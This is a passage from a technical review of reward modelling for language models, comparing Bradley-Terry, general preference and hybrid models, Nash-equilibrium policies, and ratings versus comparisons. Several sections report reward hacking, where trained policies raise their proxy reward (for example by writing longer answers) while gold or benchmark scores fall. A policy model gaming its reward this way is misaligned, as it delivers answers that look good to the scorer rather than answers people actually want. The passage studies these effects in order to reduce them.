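Everyone in this example has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when their judgements are pooled. A single person can also produce a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. For example, a reader might pick the more accurate of two answers if their accuracy differs by at least 2 points, and otherwise pick the shorter one. Answer X has an accuracy of 6 and 100 words, Y has 7 and 200 words, and Z has 8 and 300 words. The reader prefers X to Y and Y to Z for being shorter, but Z to X for being more accurate. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) note in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers have long debated whether people choose this way. Even if nobody does, pooled data can contain cycles.

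Reward vectors don't solve this if the system adds up the attribute scores. ArmoRM, for example, chooses its weights from the prompt, so it applies the same weights to X, Y and Z and gives each a single total. The mean-and-variance head can't represent a cycle either, because it gives a response more than a 50 per cent chance of winning only if its mean is higher. The categorical head can represent mild cycles. If its ten utility levels are numbered from 1 to 10, A could be equally likely to be at 2, 4 or 9, B at 1, 6 or 8, and C at 3, 5 or 7. With independent draws, A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

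### The General Preference Model

The simplest pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses as one text. Munos and colleagues, for example, prompt a language model to act as an expert rater of summaries and answer 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out two drawbacks of comparing responses directly. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 passes through the network, while scoring them with a scalar head takes 100. The order of the two responses also affects which one the model prefers, partly because of causal attention, and shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

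Their General Preference Model (GPM) reads each response separately, and its head turns the final hidden state into a vector. In the two-dimensional case, if A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the model computes

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A, B)), where σ is the logistic function. Swapping the responses changes only the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 1, and a response compared with itself gets exactly one half. If every vector has the form (r, 1), then s(A, B) = r_A − r_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

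To represent a cycle, place three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866).

The scores are

s(A, B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866.

With the vectors, each winner gets a probability of σ(0.866) = 0.704. With a scalar head, the three differences r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A add up to zero, so raising one lowers at least one other. The best fit sets all three to zero and gives each winner a probability of 0.5. The average loss is 0.693 for the scalar head and 0.351 for the vectors. GPM can also express stronger preferences, because Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1 in the training loss, which turns 0.866 into 8.66 and raises the probability to 0.9998.

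Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of coordinates. The model computes a score for each pair, weights it with a gate that depends on the prompt, and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k entries can reproduce any pattern of preferences among k responses, though their models use only two to eight entries. The backbone still processes each response once, and multiplying the vectors takes almost no compute.

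GPM learns the entries of these vectors from comparisons alone, so no entry has an assigned meaning. In the reward vectors of HelpSteer or ArmoRM, each entry scores a named attribute, such as correctness, on a scale fixed by annotators' ratings. In two dimensions, rotating all of GPM's vectors by the same angle changes every entry but leaves every preference the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs of entries can capture aspects such as helpfulness or style, but a developer can't identify those aspects from the numbers or reject a response because one entry is too low.

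### Tests on cycles and on ordinary benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built their cyclic test data from UltraFeedback's ratings on four criteria. They looked for three responses where A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on a second, and C beats A on a third, and labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples.

With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, GPM predicted 100 per cent of the labels in each dataset, and the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. The highest possible score for the Bradley-Terry model was about 67 per cent, because any ranking of three responses gets at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. Zhang and colleagues instead compare its results to random guessing. They also tested on different comparisons from the same datasets they had used for 50 rounds of training. The experiment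 confirms that GPM can fit cycles, but these cycles came from switching criteria between pairs rather than from people's choices.

They then trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench.

| Backbone | Bradley-Terry | GPM, by number of vector entries (2, 4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.9 | 80.3, 80.4, 82.3, 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90.6 | 91.4, 91.6, 91.9, 91.9 |

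The improvement is large with the small backbone and slight with the larger one. Cyclic preferences can't explain it, because each test item has one preferred and one rejected response, and a scalar can always put two responses in the right order. The vector head probably makes the small model easier to train for some reason unrelated to cycles. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPM without the gate and without fixing the vectors' length. Every version beat Bradley-Terry with the Gemma backbone, but three of the sixteen with the Llama backbone scored slightly below it.

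Zhang and colleagues also used the models to train policies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers with its own, the policies trained with GPM had higher win rates than their Bradley-Terry counterparts in all twelve matched comparisons. They also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they did worse in ten of the twelve. In the most extreme case, the GPM policy wrote answers 65 per cent longer than its counterpart's and scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, below both the counterpart (8.26) and the model before training (8.03). The researchers suggest that GPM may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but the drop on MT-Bench looks more like reward hacking.

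### A response that beats the whole cycle

Suppose three wrong answers, A, B and C, form a cycle, and a correct answer D should beat all of them. GPM cannot represent this in the two-dimensional example, because the vectors of A, B and C add up to zero. This means s(D, A) + s(D, B) + s(D, C) = 0 for any vector D, so if D beats one of them, it must lose to another.

Vectors with four entries can handle this particular cycle. However, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for vectors of any fixed length, there is some cycle that leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their solution adds a scalar reward to the vector:

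s(A, B) = r_A − r_B + (the skew-symmetric product of the two vectors).

With unit vectors and equal weights on the two parts, the product is never below −1, so D beats all three wrong answers if its reward is more than 1 above theirs. The design follows from a game theory result that any table of preference scores splits in exactly one way into a ranking part and a cyclic part. For a finite set of responses, r is each response's average score against the whole set, including its score of 0 against itself, and the cyclic part is what remains.

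Huang and colleagues report that this hybrid scores higher than both Bradley-Terry and GPM on RewardBench 2, but the gain they highlight, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, is only 1.23 points. The hybrid did especially well on ties, where several answers are equally acceptable.

### Choosing a policy when there is no single reward

If three candidate responses form a cycle, best-of-n can't return a satisfactory one, because a majority would always have preferred another candidate. Reinforcement learning likewise has no reward to maximise. Munos and colleagues replace this goal with a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that player's response. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case result:

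π* = the policy π that maximises min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

Any policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy can have a worst-case win rate above one half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy reaches one half, which guarantees that no other policy wins more than half of the comparisons against it on average. If both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner. There can be several such policies, but as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, adding the usual penalty for moving away from the original model leaves only one equilibrium. The guarantee then applies to the game with the penalty included.

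For the three equal groups, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Against this policy, one that always answers A ties when the Nash policy answers A, wins two thirds of the time when it answers B and one third when it answers C, which averages to half. When one response beats every other head to head, the Nash policy always chooses it. In the earlier example with a 60 per cent majority, that response is A, whereas the Bradley-Terry reward favours B because of the near-duplicate C.

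Munos and colleagues also show that the Nash policy is less sensitive to small changes in the population than a policy that maximises reward. In their example, one group prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and another prefers C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of people, B gets the highest Bradley-Terry reward, so the reward-maximising policy always answers B. If the shares change to 34, 33 and 33 per cent, it always answers A. The Nash policy's probabilities of answering A, B and C change only from 35, 35 and 30 per cent to 33, 33 and 34 per cent.

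Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. But the policy has no information about which group a user belongs to, so it samples from the same mixture for everyone. With the three equal groups in this section's example, each person gets their favourite response a third of the time, whereas a fixed response would give a third of people their favourite every time. The Nash policy spreads satisfaction more evenly, but it doesn't raise the average share of people who get their first choice.

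The two goals can conflict even if the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, 2 against 1, but people prefer its response only 42 per cent of the time. If any policy were available, always giving the response with the highest reward would be best for both goals, so this conflict matters only when the available policies are limited.

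Munos and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by having the policy in training generate one response and an opponent generate another. The reward is the pairwise model's probability that the policy's response wins. The policy still learns from one number per response, but that number depends on the opponent. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the original model. They prove that, for policies small enough to store as a table of probabilities, the training policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, so there is no need to store and average earlier versions.

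### Learning each pair alone takes more data

Another argument for pairwise models, from Munos and colleagues, is that a scalar reward depends on which other responses are in the training data, as the effect of C on A and B shows. With unlimited data, a pairwise model's prediction for A against B is the share of people who prefer A, regardless of which other responses are in the data.

This independence is costly if preferences do follow a scalar reward. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate the cost with K responses to one prompt and n judgements of each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs. They assume that the true probabilities are

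P(i preferred to j) = ½ + r_i − r_j,

where the rewards add up to zero and lie between −¼ and ¼. This is a simpler, linear version of the Bradley-Terry model.

An unrestricted pairwise model estimates each probability from the n judgements of that pair alone. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent judgements is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the chance of an error of at least α on a given pair at no more than 2exp(−2nα²). Adding up this chance over all M pairs shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

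largest pairwise error ≤ √( log(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

A scalar model can estimate r_i by adding up i's observed win rates minus ½ against all the other responses and dividing by K. This uses n(K − 1) judgements instead of n. The same inequality, applied to the K rewards, gives

largest scalar error ≤ √( 2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ).

The first bound is larger by a factor that grows roughly with √K. With 100 responses, 100 judgements per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.04. The actual errors also differ, though the upper bounds alone don't prove this. When win rates are near one half, the standard error for one pair is √(K/2) times as large with the unrestricted model, or about 7 times with 100 responses.

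Formenti and colleagues conclude that a general preference model can be more prone to reward hacking. Training pushes a policy towards responses that the model overrates, so the largest error matters more than the average one. They present this as a heuristic argument, and it probably exaggerates the problem in practice. Many preference datasets have only two to four responses per prompt. With four, the ratio of standard errors is 1.4, and with two there is no difference. GPM is also restricted, because it uses the same vector for a response in every comparison. For 100 responses, vectors with eight entries contain 800 numbers, while scalar rewards use 100 and scoring each pair separately would use 4,950.

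The argument also assumes that a scalar reward exists. For the cycle with two-thirds majorities, a scalar model's predictions are off by 1/6 on every pair, no matter how many judgements it learns from. By comparison, an estimate from 100 judgements of one pair has a standard error of about 0.05. The extra data a pairwise model needs is therefore justified if cycles cause errors in a scalar model that are large compared with this sampling error. Huang and colleagues' hybrid could be a compromise, since its scalar part pools the comparisons and its vector part only has to learn what the scalar part misses.

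### Searching for a preference model's errors

Formenti and colleagues propose finding the comparisons a preference model gets wrong, having people label them, and retraining the model. They can't measure errors on new responses without asking people, so they use disagreement among several models as a proxy.

They trained five simplified GPMs with 1.5-billion-parameter backbones and vectors of 16 entries, each on about 10,000 comparisons from different prompts. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled the comparisons in place of people. On new comparisons, the average prediction of the five models was wrong 24.3 per cent of the time. On the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most, measured by the variance of their five probabilities, it was wrong 40.6 per cent of the time.

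The search for such cases is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. One language model, the Leader, writes a response and learns to keep disagreement low. Another, the Follower, reads that response and learns to write an alternative that makes disagreement high. Uncertainty, measured by how close the average prediction is to one half, was somewhat better than variance at detecting errors. But the Follower could maximise uncertainty by copying the Leader's response, since every model predicts a probability of one half when a response is compared with itself.

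The share of pairs above a threshold for disagreement rose from 10 per cent before training to 33.7 per cent after it. The share of all pairs that were above the threshold and contained an error rose from 4.4 to 9.6 per cent. However, the overall error rate fell from 34.3 to 19.4 per cent, and among the trained models' pairs above the threshold it was 29.7 per cent. An annotator would therefore have found more errors per label by checking random pairs from the untrained models than by checking the trained models' high-disagreement pairs, although some of the untrained models' errors may be near-ties that hardly matter.

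The Leader was useful on its own, although it was trained only to avoid disagreement. DeepSeek preferred the Leader's responses 54.9 per cent of the time over those of a policy trained with Munos and colleagues' method.

Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that correcting the errors makes a preference model more robust. All five of their models use vectors, so the experiments also don't test whether a scalar reward model trained on the same comparisons would be harder to exploit.

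## Do ratings train a better reward model than comparisons?

Most claims about ratings also lack a matched control. For example, ArmoRM and FsfairX share a backbone but were trained on different prompts and responses, so a gap between their scores could come from the texts rather than the kind of label. A fair test needs one set of responses that people have both rated and compared.

Turning ratings into comparisons afterwards isn't good enough, because two responses that both deserve a 3 for helpfulness would be treated as a tie even if one is slightly better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) therefore published comparisons that the HelpSteer2 annotators had made alongside their ratings. Each annotator first rated both responses, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better (strength 1), better (2) or much better (3). Annotators could reject both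 responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie.

Ratings and comparisons mostly agree. The direction and strength of the preference correlate at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. But annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal ratings, so the comparisons contain distinctions that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. The labels aren't fully independent, because the same people gave both in the same task and the ratings may have influenced the comparisons.

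### Three losses for the same comparison

The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference. Let Δ be r_chosen − r_rejected and m the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues tried three losses:

plain = −log σ(Δ)

margin = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled = −m log σ(Δ)

The margin loss comes from Llama 2. It subtracts m from the gap, so a "much better" response must lead by 3 points to get the same loss as a tied pair under the plain version. The scaled loss is new in this paper and has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the dataset three times.

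| Predicted gap Δ | Strength m | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With the margin loss, a pair the model already orders correctly can still have a large loss, such as 2.13 for a gap of 1. The scaled loss puts more of its weight on strong preferences the model gets backwards. Wang and colleagues add that annotators probably make more mistakes on slight preferences, which count least under the scaled loss.

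Scaling also gives stronger preferences more weight in the loss. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people mildly preferred A and 40 per cent strongly preferred B, and the plain loss put A first. If the two groups report strengths of 1 and 3, their total weights are 0.6 and 1.2, so the fitted rewards put B first, with a two-thirds chance of beating A. This would partly meet the objection that strong preferences count no more than weak ones, provided that everyone uses the strength scale the same way. The HelpSteer2-Preference data can't be used to test this, because Wang and colleagues averaged the annotators' answers into one label per pair and dropped the pairs with the widest disagreement.

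### Results with a 70-billion-parameter backbone

Wang and colleagues trained every version on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on the original RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain | 92.7 |
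| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings alone beat the best one trained on comparisons alone by 0.3 points, or about nine of the benchmark's 2,985 tasks if all tasks counted equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference.

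Using both kinds of label worked better, but only when training on ratings came first. Training on comparisons first gave 92.2, lower than ratings alone, probably because the two methods produce scores on different scales. The best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, while ratings run from 0 to 4, so a regression that starts from that model begins with very large errors.

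The gain from adding comparisons seems to come from the annotators' extra judgements and not just from the change of loss. When Wang and colleagues replaced the annotators' comparisons with ones derived from the ratings, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.9. The annotators' comparisons also gave better results in a test with direct preference optimisation. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4 as judge, a policy trained on the annotators' comparisons scored 52.8 and one trained on converted ratings scored 47.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length, they scored 40.4 and 32.6. The starting model had scored 55.7 and 38.1, so training on the converted ratings made it worse on both tests.

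The RewardBench scores need some caution because Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to help choose the final version of each model. They also used it to choose the weights for the five attributes, which gave the five-attribute model an extra advantage, but it still scored lower than helpfulness alone. The training sets also differed somewhat. The Bradley-Terry models were trained on the 6,766 pairs left after removing near-ties and disputed pairs, while the regression models were trained on about 20,000 rated responses, or roughly 10,000 pairs.

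The scores are also dated. The best version, which used an extra step to extrapolate the model's weights, reached 94.1, the highest score on RewardBench on 1 October 2024, leaving little room for improvement. RewardBench 2 is much harder (ArmoRM scores more than 20 points lower on it than on the original) and includes questions with several equally acceptable answers. A one-point lead on the original benchmark may not carry over to RewardBench 2.

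### Forty smaller backbones

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same two sets of labels and got a very different result. They trained each of 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, once with regression on the five attributes and once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Regression did better for 37 of them. Averaging their published RewardBench scores by model size gives the following.

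| Size of backbone | Models | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion | 9 | 65.1 | 59.9 |
| 2 to 7 billion | 12 | 75.1 | 62.6 |
| Over 7 billion | 19 | 80.9 | 63.8 |
| All | 40 | 75.6 | 62.6 |

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that model size explains the conflict. They report a smaller gap for strong models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and expect it to close at 70 billion parameters. Their own results don't support this. The average gap grows from 5 points for the smallest models to 17 for the largest, and the largest model, Falcon3-10B, has the widest gap, at 28.2 points. The gap for Gemma-2-9B is 15.8 points, above the overall average.

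Binary labels explain at most part of the difference. Ahrabian and colleagues used only the direction of each preference, whereas ratings also show how far apart two responses are. But Wang and colleagues gained only 1.2 points by adding preference strength to the loss, so strength would have to matter far more to small models to explain an average gap of 13 points.

Regression had more data because HelpSteer2-Preference leaves ties out of the comparisons, while ratings of two equally good responses can still teach a model what a response rated 3 looks like. Regression also had more training updates. With 64 examples per update, one pass through 6,766 comparisons makes about 106 updates, while two passes through about 20,000 ratings make over 600.

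The most likely explanation is that many of the Bradley-Terry runs failed. The Bradley-Terry version of Falcon3-10B scored 53.1 on ordinary chat, RewardBench's easiest category, where guessing would score 50. Its regression counterpart scored 95.5. Ahrabian and colleagues also report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss. Yet the loss works at this size. In the tests of the General Preference Model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained with it on about 80,000 comparisons scored 90.6, while Ahrabian and colleagues' Bradley-Terry version scored 68.7. Their study is therefore good evidence that regression is safer when a developer has a small backbone and only a few thousand pairs, but weak evidence that ratings contain more useful information than comparisons.

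### Getting the order right without Bradley-Terry

If training with the Bradley-Terry loss is fragile, a developer can keep the comparisons and change the loss. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, which means that it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. For any two responses with true rewards r_1 and r_2, the learned rewards r̂_1 and r̂_2 should satisfy

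(r̂_1 − r̂_2)(r_1 − r_2) > 0.

Any strictly increasing function of the true reward passes this test. Best-of-n then picks the same response as it would with the true reward, even if the model's predicted preference probabilities are wrong.

Nobody can observe the true order, so the model has to learn it from annotators who make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger. Suppose the model disagrees with the annotators on at most a share δε of pairs, and the annotators are right with a probability of at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε on all but a share κ of pairs. Then the model orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly.

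The conditions are very demanding. With ε = δ = 0.05, the annotators must be right 97 per cent of the time and the model may disagree with them on only 0.25 per cent of pairs, and even then the guarantee covers at most 75 per cent of pairs. The theorem shows that a model trained to agree with noisy labels can learn the right order without the Bradley-Terry form, but it doesn't describe a realistic dataset.

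Order consistency also isn't enough for reinforcement learning, because the policy's expected reward depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. For example, taking the square root of every positive reward keeps single responses in the same order but can make the policy more cautious. Sun and colleagues claim only that order is enough for settings such as sampling-based optimisation, which includes best-of-n.

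Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. It splits each comparison into two separate examples, labels the chosen response a winner and the rejected one a loser, and minimises

loss = −log σ(r_chosen) − log σ(−r_rejected).

The classifier learns the probability that a response wins, without seeing the response it was compared with. If opponents are chosen at random, that probability is the response's average win rate, or Borda count. In the ideal case, the classifier therefore ranks responses in the same order as a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The two methods differ in how well they learn from limited, noisy data.

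To test this, Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on embeddings (vectors that a language model computes for each text), which stayed fixed during training. They compared a Bradley-Terry network with two classifiers, one using the same type of network and the other using decision trees. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with labelling error rates from 5 to 38 per cent. Sun and colleagues then measured how much best-of-500 raised the score given by the simulated annotator's reward model.

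The classifiers generally did better and lost less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' advantage on noisier labels is surprising because the simulated annotators were right with probability σ(β × the true gap), where β sets their reliability. That is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, so the Bradley-Terry network had the correct model of the annotators' mistakes, yet those mistakes reduced its performance more. The experiment doesn't show whether the result would hold with human annotators or if the backbone were also trained.

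Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. This improved the reward models, most of all when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Comparisons, like ratings, can therefore link the scores of responses to different prompts. But a simulated annotator already has a number for every response, whereas a person may have no stable opinion about whether a poem is better than an explanation of a tax form.

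### Training one backbone on both

Developers who have both kinds of label can train on both at once. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang and colleagues add the losses of a comparison head and an attribute head on one backbone. The heads share no weights, so they influence each other only through the backbone. A comparison pushes two hidden states apart along the comparison head's weights, w. A rating moves one hidden state along w_j, the row of the attribute head's weights for attribute j, until the predicted rating fits. If w and w_j point in similar directions, progress on one task helps the other.

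The theory behind the method has two steps. The first limits the average error in the predicted probability of preference to a quarter of the average of √(2 × MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. If the MSE is 0.08, for example, the probabilities are off by at most 0.1 on average. The second is the claim that, with enough data, training the two heads together gives each a lower MSE than training it alone, because both kinds of label help to estimate the same backbone parameters.

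That claim assumes that one set of backbone parameters is right for both tasks and that training finds the best estimate of it, but real training guarantees neither. The same reasoning applies to extra comparisons, so it doesn't show that ratings are especially useful.

Most of the gains that Zhang and colleagues report come from adding a second dataset. A preliminary test with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instead derived the comparisons from the ratings, so they added no new judgements. Combining the rating and comparison losses still improved the model's score on RewardBench. With UltraFeedback, the model scored 50.0 with ratings alone, 52.9 with the derived comparisons alone and about 56 with both. With HelpSteer2, it scored 51.3 with ratings alone and about 57 with both.

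But these baselines are barely better than guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues reached 77.7 with the same backbone and HelpSteer2's ratings. They chose the attribute weights to fit a validation set, while Zhang and colleagues took a plain average, which might explain part of the difference. The second loss may therefore have made up for poor training. Adding comparisons derived from the ratings brought no improvement with the 70-billion-parameter backbone, where regression alone already worked well.

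### Reward hacking under distribution shift

Zhang and colleagues' main argument for joint training is that it makes reward hacking harder. To measure this, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. They optimised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy against each reward model they had trained, using PPO and best-of-n with up to 405 samples. A reward that rises while the gold score falls indicates hacking.

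In the first setting, the training comparisons and the policy's prompts both came from the Unified-Feedback collection. When the policy was trained with PPO on a comparison-only reward, its gold score rose slowly and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the joint model, the gold score rose throughout.

To create a distribution shift, they trained the reward models on Skywork's 80,000 comparisons but kept the policy's prompts from Unified-Feedback. They used HelpSteer2's ratings only for responses that also appeared in the comparisons, so the joint model had more labels but no new texts. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone, the joint model led to the highest gold scores under both PPO and best-of-n. It did about as well when they used only its comparison head, which suggests that the ratings had improved the shared hidden state.

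Training separate models on comparisons and ratings was less reliable than training the joint model. Optimizing for their combined score steadily raised the gold score, but in best-of-n sampling the combined score did worse than the comparison model alone because the rating model was weak. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone, the comparison-only model showed no clear reward hacking under the shift, although the joint model reached higher gold scores.

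These results favour training on both labels if the gold model is a good substitute for people. It had trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so the prompts were of a kind it had already seen, and it could make some of the same errors as the other models. Zhang and colleagues also didn't try a joint model with only a helpfulness rating, so the improvement could come from the separate attributes or from a second overall judgement of each response.

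### Separating format, strength and attributes

Of the three possible advantages of ratings, preference strength has the clearest support. When Wang and colleagues replaced the plain Bradley-Terry loss with the scaled version and changed nothing else, the score rose by 1.2 points. The margin loss used the same strengths but brought no overall gain, so the benefit also depends on how the loss uses them. Preference strength isn't unique to ratings, since annotators can also report it when they compare responses.

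There is no evidence that predicting extra attributes improves the overall score. Predicting all five attributes gave a lower score than predicting helpfulness alone, even with weights tuned on the benchmark.

The evidence is thinnest on whether the label format itself matters. With a large backbone, ratings and comparisons performed almost equally well when the comparisons included preference strength. With small backbones and little data, models were much easier to train with squared error, but that may be due to the loss rather than the labels.

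An experiment that separates these effects would need several versions of the labels for the same pairs of responses, including near-ties. One group of annotators should give the ratings and another the comparisons, so that one judgement can't influence the other.

| Labels | Loss |
|---|---|
| Choice only | Plain Bradley-Terry |
| Choice with strength | Scaled Bradley-Terry |
| Choice and strength derived from helpfulness ratings | Scaled Bradley-Terry |
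| Helpfulness rating | Squared error |
| Five attribute ratings | Squared error |

Comparing choices alone with choices plus preference strength would show how much recording strength helps. Comparing the direct choices with the derived ones would isolate the effect of asking people to compare responses, because both use the same loss. Comparing the derived choices with the helpfulness ratings would isolate the effect of the loss, because both start from the same judgements. The last two versions differ only in the extra attributes.

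The test should cover backbones from about 1 to 70 billion parameters, tune each version equally on held-out data, and evaluate the results with RewardBench 2 and people's judgements of the trained policies. It should also record the annotators' time, because five ratings per response may take much longer than one choice per pair, and a developer with a fixed budget could collect more pairs instead.

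## Is the information missing from the hidden state, or ignored by the head?

In Zhang and colleagues' joint training, ratings improved the comparison head only by changing the hidden state that both heads use. Most developers, though, start from a reward model that someone else has trained. If its score fails to reflect some attribute, such as whether an answer is harmful, the backbone may not have encoded that attribute in the hidden state, or the head may be ignoring it. A fault in the head is far easier to fix.

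If the score doesn't reflect an attribute, the original language model may never have represented that attribute at the final token, or reward training may have overwritten the representation. Or the hidden state may still contain the attribute in a direction orthogonal to the head's weights, so the score doesn't change with it.

| What happened to the attribute | Does a new head on the same frozen reward model help? | Possible repair |
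|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | No | Another backbone, or more training of this one |
| Removed by reward training | No | A head on the original language model, or reward training that protects the hidden state |
| Encoded but ignored | Yes | A new head |

Whether a hidden state encodes an attribute is a matter of degree. Two different texts almost never produce exactly the same list of several thousand numbers, so in a strict sense the hidden state retains nearly everything about a text. The useful test is whether a simple model can extract the attribute after being trained on a limited number of examples. If only a nonlinear network can extract it, a new linear row won't recover it, though a two-layer head might.

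### Probes for six attributes

A probe tests directly whether the hidden state contains the information. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark of such probes, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze a reward model, set its head aside, and train a linear classifier to predict one attribute from the final token's hidden state. The classifier has one row of weights per label, and its loss is the negative log probability of the correct label.

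The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades responses on four levels of harm, and the labels for the other five attributes come from the HelpSteer ratings. The Easy version merges the original levels into two labels, so that helpfulness ratings of 0 to 2 count as unhelpful and 3 or 4 as helpful. The Hard version uses three labels. Each task has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

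| Model | Average accuracy, Easy | Average accuracy, Hard |
|---|---|---|
| General Preference Model, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6 | 67.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.2 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 75.2 | 62.0 |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 71.8 | 59.1 |

The paper's text gives the General Preference Model 64.5 on Hard, but its results tables list 67.0, which is also the mean of the six separate scores.

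The paper also contradicts itself about the baselines. The main text describes them as reward models trained on preference data, while the captions of the full results describe them as models without such training. The captions are more plausible because the baselines have the names of ordinary chat models, and Huo and colleagues use the gap between them and the reward models as evidence that preference training improves the hidden state.

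If the captions are right, the table compares models before and after reward training, and the training adds 4 to 5 points in every case. Each of the six attribute probes is also more accurate in all three reward models than in the corresponding chat models, on both Easy and Hard. These results show no sign that reward training removed information about the six attributes from these models.

### A constant guess scores almost as well

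The averages are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the most common label probably scores about 74 on Easy. Two weak reward models with different backbones, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, have almost the same six scores on Easy, averaging 74.4 and 74.5. The most likely explanation is that their probes learned nothing and always predicted the most common label.

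| Attribute, Easy version | Constant guess (inferred) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FsfairX | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 77.1 | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 71.1 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 87.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 82.2 |

Results are clearly above the constant guess only on harmlessness. Even the version of URM with the highest Easy average, 80.6, is only 3.0 points above the guess on helpfulness and 1.1 on correctness.

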